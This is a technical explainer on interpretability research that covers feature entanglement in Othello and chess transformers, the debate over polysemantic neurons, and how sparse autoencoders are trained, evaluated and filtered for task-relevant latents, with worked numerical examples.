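Games entangle features even when a network has enough dimensions to represent them separately. "Black" and "mine" describe the same discs on Black's turns and differ only on White's turns. Other pairs of features always vary together. For example, an Othello board always holds four more discs than the number of moves played, so no legal game can show whether a network counts discs or moves. A researcher would have to erase a disc from the network's internal representation of the board and check which count better predicts its later behaviour. If nothing in the network depends on the difference, there is little reason to call the two counts separate features.

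Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that tend to be active together. The networks usually represented such features at right angles. With fewer dimensions available, they placed the features close together, and with too few even for that, they merged them. For two correlated features $a$ and $b$, a merged code stores only $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discards the difference, so "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$" give the same activation. No probe or edit at that layer can then separate the two features.

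According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network can arrange correlated features so that the interference from their overlap reinforces the signal. For example, if two neighbouring discs usually have the same owner, a reading for one that picks up a little of the other will usually shift in the right direction. It will shift in the wrong direction on boards where the owners differ, and a researcher needs those boards to test the two squares separately.

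*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from a formal model that frequent co-occurrence of features makes the latents of a sparse autoencoder polysemantic, whether or not the features are correlated. For example, if two squares on a board are each filled in 80% of positions, independently, both are filled in 64% of positions even though they are uncorrelated. Late Othello positions, where most squares are full, should therefore be a hard case.

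Another source of entanglement is a code that mixes position with content. Suppose a network stored a board by adding a vector $r$ for each filled square and a vector $f$ for the owner of each disc. A board with "theirs" on D4 and "mine" on D5 would give

$$r_{D4} + f_{\text{theirs}} + r_{D5} + f_{\text{mine}}$$

Swapping the owners on the board gives the same sum. Elhage and colleagues mention that neuroscientists call this the binding problem. For example, "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" alone don't determine which colour goes with which shape.

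The tensor product code that Lee and colleagues used avoids the problem by multiplying the square's vector by the state's. Position and content then no longer have separate directions, so a researcher cannot add the same "mine" direction to the activation for every square. If two square vectors also overlap, editing one square changes the scores on the other. When the square vectors have length 1, changing D4 from "theirs" to "mine" changes the scores on D5 by $r_{D4} \cdot r_{D5}$ times as much as those on D4. In the probe of Lee and colleagues, nearby squares tend to have similar vectors, so these side effects would mostly fall on neighbouring squares, which often decide whether a move is legal. The near-perfect edits suggest that the side effects are small in practice. A related complication can arise in maze networks, because the code for one connection may have two parts.

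### Are neurons cleaner than the standard view holds?

To ask whether neurons are polysemantic, we first have to define which activations count as neurons. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so the axes of that layer are special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because we could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's behavior. We therefore have no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

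When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy network, features lined up with neurons. Dense features each got their own neuron, sparse features shared neurons, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. This supported what became the standard view, that neurons are polysemantic because networks have more features than neurons. But a shortage of neurons cannot be the only cause. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights produced polysemantic neurons in networks with enough capacity to avoid them.

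Some of the evidence for widespread polysemanticity also depends on a loose test. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active on each class of a dataset. For the two classes of IMDB film reviews, these sets overlapped by more than 60%. Chance alone would give an overlap of 30%, and any neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both sets.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had earlier helped find the best-known example of superposition in an image model, but now calls that example a misreading because no later neuron reads the combination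 that was supposed to hide the feature.

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of MLP neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. Counting poles separately also makes the result look cleaner, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one main job each.

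The essay explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things too. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A network short of neurons has one for cars in general, while a larger network has separate neurons for different cars. This conflicts with the standard view that a network short of neurons packs unrelated features together. The basic version of the toy model could hardly have shown related features merging, because its features were independent. When Elhage and colleagues introduced correlated features, some of them did merge.

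A companion study with more measurements, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic. Written descriptions of the neurons were enough to distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy.

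Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic later that month, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John" (the tool is John the Ripper), which connects inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to serve one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

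One of the replies that soon followed, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured in 23 open models how many neurons must stay on at each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Part of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons also came from how mixture-of-experts models assign tokens to experts, at least in two models that Tigges and colleagues had not studied. The neuron counts don't test how many meanings each neuron has, so Cammarata's 90% could be right even if a complete account of one prediction would be unmanageably long.

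All of these measurements concern MLP neurons in large language models, so they don't show that the residual stream is free of superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, arguing that the stream needs compression more and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. This seems a reasonable reading of the evidence so far, though Linsefors offers it as a belief and limits it to well-trained networks at or near full capacity.

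In game networks, the naked-single neurons and Nanda's layer-5 neuron are encouraging cases, but they are too few to show how common clean neurons are. Clean neurons would help find directions in the stream, because each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steered language models about as well as trained methods did, but the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Clean MLP neurons would not give a complete list of features. In OthelloGPT, the vectors that mark a square as filled come from attention heads in the first layer, so a survey of MLP neurons alone could miss them.

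## How does a sparse autoencoder take activations apart?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary. Its training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and the use of few directions, so an SAE can do well in training even if its directions match nothing on the board.

### The algorithm

An SAE works on the activations of one layer. Karvonen and colleagues used the residual stream after the sixth layer in both OthelloGPT and the chess model, and trained each SAE on 300 million tokens. They kept only activations from the token just before White's move, to keep the player to move constant.

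The next step is to centre and scale the activations. Cao and colleagues subtract the mean activation $\mu$ and multiply the result by a constant:

$$x' = s\,(x - \mu), \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{512}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}}$$

The average squared length is then 512, or 1 per coordinate, so a given sparsity setting should have a similar effect on different layers. Karvonen and colleagues used the raw stream instead. Either choice can work, but anyone who uses the SAE later has to prepare activations the same way.

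The encoder turns the prepared activation $x$ into a list of latent values $f$, and the decoder turns the list back into an activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each latent has a value $f_i$, which is zero or positive, and a dictionary direction $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_d$. The dictionaries of Karvonen and colleagues had 4,096 or 8,192 latents, 8 or 16 times the width of the stream. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

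$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why every direction $d_i$ must have length 1. Otherwise, an SAE could halve every latent value and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the latent values any sparser.

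### One activation by hand

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is $(5, 1)$, $b_d = (3, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The dictionary has three directions at 120° to one another: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, with a bias of −0.2 for each latent.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract $b_d$ | (2, 0) |
| Dot product with each direction | 2, −1, −1 |
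| Add the encoder bias | 1.8, −1.2, −1.2 |
| Apply the ReLU | 1.8, 0, 0 |
| Multiply by the directions and add $b_d$ | (4.8, 1) |
| Squared error | 0.04 |
| L1 penalty, 0.4 × 1.8 | 0.72 |
| Loss | 0.76 |

The L1 penalty makes the code sparse. The three directions add up to zero, so the values (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) give the same reconstruction and therefore the same reconstruction error. Their L1 sums are 2 and 5, so the penalty is lower for (2, 0, 0).

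The penalty also makes the reconstruction too small. A value of 2 would rebuild the activation exactly, but its loss would be 0.80, more than the 0.76 above. For a single latent whose correct value is $a$, the loss $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the penalty lowers every active latent by $\lambda/2$, an effect called shrinkage. In an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the SAE reconstructs only half of the true value. This doesn't make the code sparser, since one latent is active either way.

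Researchers measure shrinkage in a trained SAE by finding the single number that gives the best fit to the activations when they divide all the SAE's reconstructions by it. With no shrinkage, the number is 1. Karvonen and colleagues found values of around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, so the Othello reconstructions were about a fifth too small.

### What the variants change

Ideally, the penalty would count active latents instead of adding up their values. Training can't minimise that count directly, because it changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. The main variants work around this problem in different ways.

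In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder switches each latent on or off and another sets its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the switching. Because the switch has no gradient, the penalty acts on the positive part of the score that determines whether the latent is on. A further loss term trains these scores to reconstruct the activation too. In tests on language models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for similar reconstruction accuracy. Each training step took up to 50% more computation.

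JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$ and leaves values above it unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and no bias, the first latent in the worked example would be 2, with no shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains the thresholds by directly penalising the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient because that number has no useful gradient of its own.

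Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use TopK, which replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit. It keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across $n$ activations, wherever they occur. For example, if $k = 2$ and a batch contains two activations, one with latent values of 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2 and the other with 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, TopK keeps two from each, including the weak 0.4. BatchTopK keeps 3.0 from the first and all three from the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so the result for one activation doesn't depend on the others.

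Karvonen and colleagues introduced p-annealing, which keeps the original architecture and changes the penalty to $\lambda \sum_i f_i^{\,p}$. Training starts with $p = 1$, the ordinary L1 penalty, and gradually lowers $p$ to 0.2, because starting at a low $p$ tended to leave training stuck in poor solutions. A latent with value 4 receives four times the penalty of a latent with value 1 when $p = 1$, but only 1.3 times the penalty when $p = 0.2$, so by the end of training the penalty depends mostly on how many latents are active. On board-game models, p-annealing performed about as well as the Gated SAE, which requires more compute.

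### Dead latents

A latent that never activates is called dead. It adds nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder weights receive no gradient and it cannot recover without intervention. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent it.

Several methods reduce the number of dead latents. Resampling periodically resets them to point towards activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly. "Ghost gradients", which Spies and colleagues used for their maze models, send a training signal through a reconstruction made from the dead latents. Gao and colleagues' AuxK loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave. Combined with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, this loss left only 7% of latents dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

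Many latents are dead before training starts, although these methods treat dead latents as a problem that arises during training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a coordinate that is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a starting weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gets a constant +10 and is always active, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never active.

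Let $r$ be the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The expected share of latents that start with a negative score on every input is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{r}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost none for $r = 1$, 20% for $r = 5$ and 39% for $r = 15$, and approaches 50%. TopK SAEs lose more, because some latents have positive scores but never rank among the top $k$.

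AuxK does not revive latents whose scores are always negative, because it also applies a ReLU. These latents recover only as the bias $b_d$ learns the mean of the data. In experiments with $r$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. The simple solution is to start $b_d$ at the mean, which is equivalent to centring the data. For the protein model AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Language models such as GPT-2 had few dead latents even without this change.

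Sparsity settings can also affect how many latents appear dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs at low L0, even with an auxiliary loss. Those latents did activate occasionally, but too rarely for the test to detect. A chess latent for a rare event, such as an en passant capture, could be missed in the same way, so a researcher should check that the sample is long enough before discarding "dead" latents.

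### Measuring quality without labels

Researchers usually report three measures, none of which uses the state of the board. The first is L0, the average number of latents active on one activation. The second, variance explained, compares the reconstruction error with the variation in the activations, summed over coordinates $j$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big[(x - \hat{x})_j\big]}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}[x_j]}$$

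The third, loss recovered, tests whether the reconstruction is good enough for the rest of the model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{clean}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's ordinary next-token loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged.

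Replacing the residual stream with zeros harms a model's predictions so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well by comparison. An SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula. But when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

A sparse autoencoder can score perfectly even if its latents do not match properties of the task. Suppose a network represents two facts, "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine", along perpendicular directions. Each has the value 1 when true, and each is true half the time, independently of the other. One dictionary has a latent for each fact. Another has a latent for D4 without D5, one for D5 without D4, and one for both. An encoder with a ReLU can compute either set of latents.

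| Measure | One latent per fact | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average L1 sum | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Variance explained | 100% | 100% |
| Loss recovered | 100% | 100% |
| Best F1 score of one latent for "D4 is mine" | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The second dictionary is sparser and equally accurate, so it scores better on the usual measures. Training would also favour it, because its L1 penalty is lower. Yet no single latent in it indicates whether D4 is mine, since each of the two that involve D4 is inactive in half of the cases where D4 is mine. In the extreme case, as Gao and colleagues point out, an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own latent. It would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but it would be only a lookup table.

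Real SAEs show the same problem in a milder form. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents scored equally well on measures that don't use labels, but the larger ones did better when measured against the board. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT, with L0 between 184 and 260. F1 scores for rebuilding the board from their latents ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Some of that gap may come from differences in reconstruction, since the SAEs were matched only on L0, but SAEs with similar L0 can clearly have different latents.

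### Choosing L0 and dictionary size for a board game

Language-model SAEs rely on only a tiny share of features being active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models worked best at an L0 of about 200, or 0.6% of the dictionary. An Othello board has 34 discs after 30 moves, so 34 of the 128 possible statements "this square is mine" or "this square is theirs" are true, or 27%. An SAE with one latent per statement would need an L0 of 34 for the discs alone, and more for anything else in the residual stream, such as the latest move.

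The number of discs also changes during the game, from 14 after ten moves to 54 after fifty. A TopK SAE with $k = 34$ would have too many latents early in the game and too few later. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can use more latents on fuller boards, so they are a more natural choice for Othello.

Setting L0 too low damages the latents, and reconstruction error doesn't show the damage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, an SAE with the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88. A trained SAE lowered the error to 2.73 by mixing correlated features, so that each latent also reconstructed part of the features that tended to occur with its own. In Othello, a latent for "D4 is mine" might include part of "D5 is mine", because neighbouring discs often have the same owner.

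Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. An SAE trained with L0 too high at first still found the true features once L0 was lowered to the right value, but one that started too low did not fully recover. It therefore seems safer to start high when the right L0 is uncertain.

There is a limit to how high L0 should be, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions, which is 512 in OthelloGPT. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE types, whose default settings gave L0 values from 32.5, slightly less than the average number of discs, to 1,808, more than three times the number of dimensions. They found the best configuration of each type, judging partly on the board, and averaged the L0 values to get a target of 219.

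To choose L0 without labels, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing the dictionary directions with one another. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs should be lowest near the right L0. This was true in their artificial data, but in one language model the minimum was broad, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values of L0.

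Board games let researchers choose an SAE more directly, by scoring its latents against known properties of the position. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess transformer that imitates players of different strengths. The researchers trained SAEs with dictionaries from 1 to 16 times the width of the input and a range of sparsity penalties. To choose among them, they scored the latents on 29 properties of the position, such as checks and open files, and 64 piece locations. They kept these separate from the concepts they studied later, because reusing the same labels would have made the final result look better than it was. They chose the largest dictionary size, 16,384 latents, so an even larger one might have done better.

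An Othello dictionary of 8,192 latents already has 64 latents for every fact about a disc. A larger dictionary can still help if the SAE uses many of its latents for tokens or combinations of squares, but it can also let the SAE learn more of these combinations.

### Errors in preparing the data

In OthelloGPT, activations after the layer that Cao and colleagues study have a length of about 300 at the first position of each game and about 23 at other positions. The first position is an attention sink, which means that attention heads give it weight largely regardless of its content. Cao and colleagues leave it out when they measure how activations change from move to move.

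By a rough calculation, leaving in the first of a game's 59 activations would lower the scaling factor $s$ from about 1 to about 0.5. The squared length of the first activation is about 90,000, and that of each of the others is about 530, so the first accounts for about 75% of the total. Halving the activations divides the squared error by four but the L1 penalty only by two, so the same $\lambda$ would give sparsity twice as much weight relative to the squared error at the other 58 positions.

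The first position would also inflate variance explained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this effect in ten language models, where a few extremely large values can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the remaining variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}$$

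One of their SAEs explained 99.96% of all variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but left 33% of the variance outside the share $w$ unexplained. For OthelloGPT, taking $w$ as 0.75 multiplies the unexplained fraction by 4, so an SAE that reported 95% of variance explained would miss 20% of the variance that could describe the board.

Large activations also affect which latents look important. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction with one latent or with many whose other components cancel, much as (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) gave the same result in the worked example. TopK does not penalise large values, so each training run can find a different combination. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 latents by how much the model's loss rose without them. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK, the same penalty that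 causes shrinkage, raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or accuracy.

Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred. Dropping the first position is simpler but does not always work. In GPT-2 it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed above 99%. OthelloGPT looks more like GPT-2, since its activations at other positions have ordinary lengths. A researcher can easily check this by recomputing the share without the first position.

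An SAE trained without these activations should not be applied to them later. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the largest activations and then applied it to every token, its squared error was 3.5 times that of always guessing the mean. Replacing GPT-2's activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an SAE trained on all tokens. For OthelloGPT, this means keeping the original activation at the first position and substituting reconstructions only at later moves.

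## How are the features that encode the task picked out?

A sparse autoencoder trained on a board-game transformer produces thousands of unlabeled latents. In a chess model, Karvonen and colleagues found some that responded to the position, such as a knight on f3 or a rook that threatens a queen anywhere on the board. Many others responded only to tokens in the input. Researchers use several filters to separate the two kinds, and each has a typical error.

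A latent can pass a filter with a perfect score and still encode only the last token. Suppose a latent in OthelloGPT is active exactly when the latest move was C4. The disc on C4 then belongs to the player who just moved, so "C4 is theirs" is true for the player to move whenever the latent is active. A researcher can detect such a latent by testing it on positions where C4 is theirs but an earlier move filled it, because the latent is never active on those positions.

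### Comparing paired inputs

The simplest method is to run the network on two inputs that differ in the property of interest and keep the latents whose values change most. But the inputs usually differ in other ways too. In Othello, if White answers C5 with C6 instead of C4, the colours of the discs on D4 and D5 are swapped, but a different square is also filled and the last token is different. The latents that change most may be the ones for the tokens C4 and C6.

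Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that always accompany the property. Latents also have different typical values, so the latent that changes most may not be the most relevant one.

### Scoring one latent at a time

With labelled positions, a researcher can treat each latent as a classifier that answers "yes" when it is active. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

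$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

AUROC, another common score, is the probability that the latent has a higher value at a random position with the property than at a random position without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Suppose a property is true in 200 of 1,000 positions, and a latent is active in 100 positions, 98 of which have the property. The latent's precision is 0.98, its recall is 98/200 = 0.49, and its F1 is 0.65. The table compares this latent with three alternatives, treating each latent as either on or off.

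| Classifier | Active on | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latent above | 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| A broader latent | 400 | 190 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| A latent that is always active | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The first latent or a second one like it | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first two latents have almost the same F1, but one is nearly always correct when it fires and misses half the cases, while the other fires on almost all of them and more than half of its activations are false positives. The broader latent has the higher AUROC.

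AUROC is most misleading for rare properties. If a property is true in 10 of 1,000 positions, a latent that is active on nine of them and on 99 others has an AUROC of 0.90, yet the property is true in only 8% of the positions where the latent is active. F1 is misleading for common properties, because a latent that is always active scores $2p/(1+p)$ for a property that is true in a share $p$ of positions. This score is 0.95 when $p$ is 0.9. Late in an Othello game, when most squares are full, any latent that is usually active will have a high F1 score for detecting that a given square is filled.

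A latent can also score well because the label nearly coincides with a simpler property. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, searched an OthelloGPT for latents that encode "stable" discs, which no later move can flip. Across 104,000 boards, latents with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4. But a disc in a corner is always stable, so a latent that detects a filled corner would pass that threshold.

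The labels also contain errors, because Du and colleagues counted an edge disc as stable if it was next to a stable disc of either colour. For example, a white disc on A2 next to a black disc on A1 is not stable, because Black can flip it by playing on A3 if that square is empty. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the latents varied between training runs and may represent edge and corner patterns instead of stability. A network trained on random games also has no obvious use for stability.

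### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues turned these scores into two measures of a whole dictionary. Both start by switching each latent on or off at a threshold $t$, set as a fraction of its highest observed value:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They tried ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Coverage asks whether each property has its own latent. For every property $g$ in a set $G$, it takes the F1 of the best latent at the best threshold, and then averages over the properties:

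$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Board reconstruction asks whether the latents together determine the board. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues found every property that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was true whenever at least one of its high-precision latents was active:

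$$\hat g_t(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for any latent } i \text{ with high precision for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then compared the full set of predictions $\hat b_t(x)$ with the true board $b$ and averaged over the test positions:

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \max_t F_1\big(\hat b_t(x);\, b\big)$$

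Empty squares do not count, so a dictionary gets no credit for the many squares on which nothing stands.

A dictionary that splits each property among several precise latents can have low coverage but high reconstruction. The latent in the worked case adds only 0.65 to the coverage sum if no other latent does better. Its precision is above 0.95, so it also qualifies for board reconstruction, and if a second latent fires on the other half of the cases, the two together reach an F1 of 0.98.

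A high-precision rule typically errs by accepting latents that give correct predictions for the wrong reason, like the one for the latest move. Such latents contribute little to board reconstruction, because the latest move determines the state of only a few squares. Errors also add up when any one latent can trigger a prediction. Suppose ten latents are all active on the same 95 true cases, and each is also active on five false cases that no other latent is active on. Each has a precision of 0.95, but the combined rule makes 50 errors and its precision falls to 0.66.

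As written, the reconstruction formula also uses the best threshold for each test board, and finding that threshold requires knowing the answer. Fixing one threshold on the training games would be a stricter test.

### Matches that arise by chance

A search through thousands of latents will find some that match a property by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 8,192 latents, each active on ten random positions, and a property is true at half of all positions. The probability that the property is true at all ten of a latent's positions is 1/1,024, so about eight latents will have perfect precision by chance. A latent that is active on 100 independent positions would almost never reach 95% precision by chance.

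The positions must also come from different games, because ten successive boards from one game provide little more evidence than one board. Testing the chosen latents on new games, as Karvonen and colleagues did for board reconstruction, rules out most accidental matches.

Testing on new games doesn't rule out matches that depend on the input alone, so the baseline for these, as with probes, is an untrained network. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and ran the same search. In Othello, the random network scored 0.27 on coverage, compared with 0.52 for the trained one, but only 0.08 on board reconstruction, compared with 0.95.

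A latent that is always active is an even simpler baseline. If 47% of squares hold a disc and each player owns half of the discs, its F1 for "this square is mine" is roughly 0.38. That is higher than the random network's coverage, so a study of Othello should report both baselines.

In language models, by contrast, SAEs for random networks can score about as well as those for trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and found this in many settings, both for reconstruction and for how well automatically written descriptions fitted the latents. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned.

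### Combining several latents

Filters that score latents one at a time miss properties that the dictionary splits across several latents. For example, a dictionary with one latent for each combination of D4 and D5 has no single latent for "D4 is mine", but two of its latents together determine it exactly.

A sparse probe finds such groups. It is a linear classifier that may use only a few latents, and the limit is essential. Since an SAE rebuilds the activation $x$ as $b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, any direction $w$ that an ordinary probe uses satisfies

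$$w \cdot x \approx w \cdot b_d + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

A probe with access to every latent can copy the ordinary probe by giving latent $i$ the weight $w \cdot d_i$. Its accuracy would show that the SAE had preserved the information, but not that any single latent represents the property.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether latent 12 is above 0.3, and each result determines the next test, so it can find a combination such as "latent 12 is active and latent 40 is not". Both methods can select a stand-in, such as a latent for D5 that helps to predict D4. They can also miss duplicates, because once one latent separates the cases, a second latent with the same information adds nothing.

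Language models have no true labels for checking the selected latents, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* proposes judging SAEs by whether they improve performance on practical tasks, such as probing with scarce or noisy data.

### Latents that recur across training runs

Another filter needs no labels. A researcher trains several SAEs that differ only in their random seed, and keeps the latents that recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the $N = 95$ others contained a similar direction:

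$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

The average was about 0.75, and most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, and 38.9% of them contained the term "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Switching off unstable latents damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than switching off stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity.

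This filter can discard real structure. Unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but the subspaces they spanned did. If a network represents the three states of an Othello square in a plane, one SAE might place three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs across the two SAEs are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so every latent would count as unstable even though both sets of latents span the same plane.

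Stability also depends on the SAE's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents in SAEs trained on the same network were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Six statistics from a single run predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which latents would be stable, so researchers may be able to estimate stability without training many SAEs.

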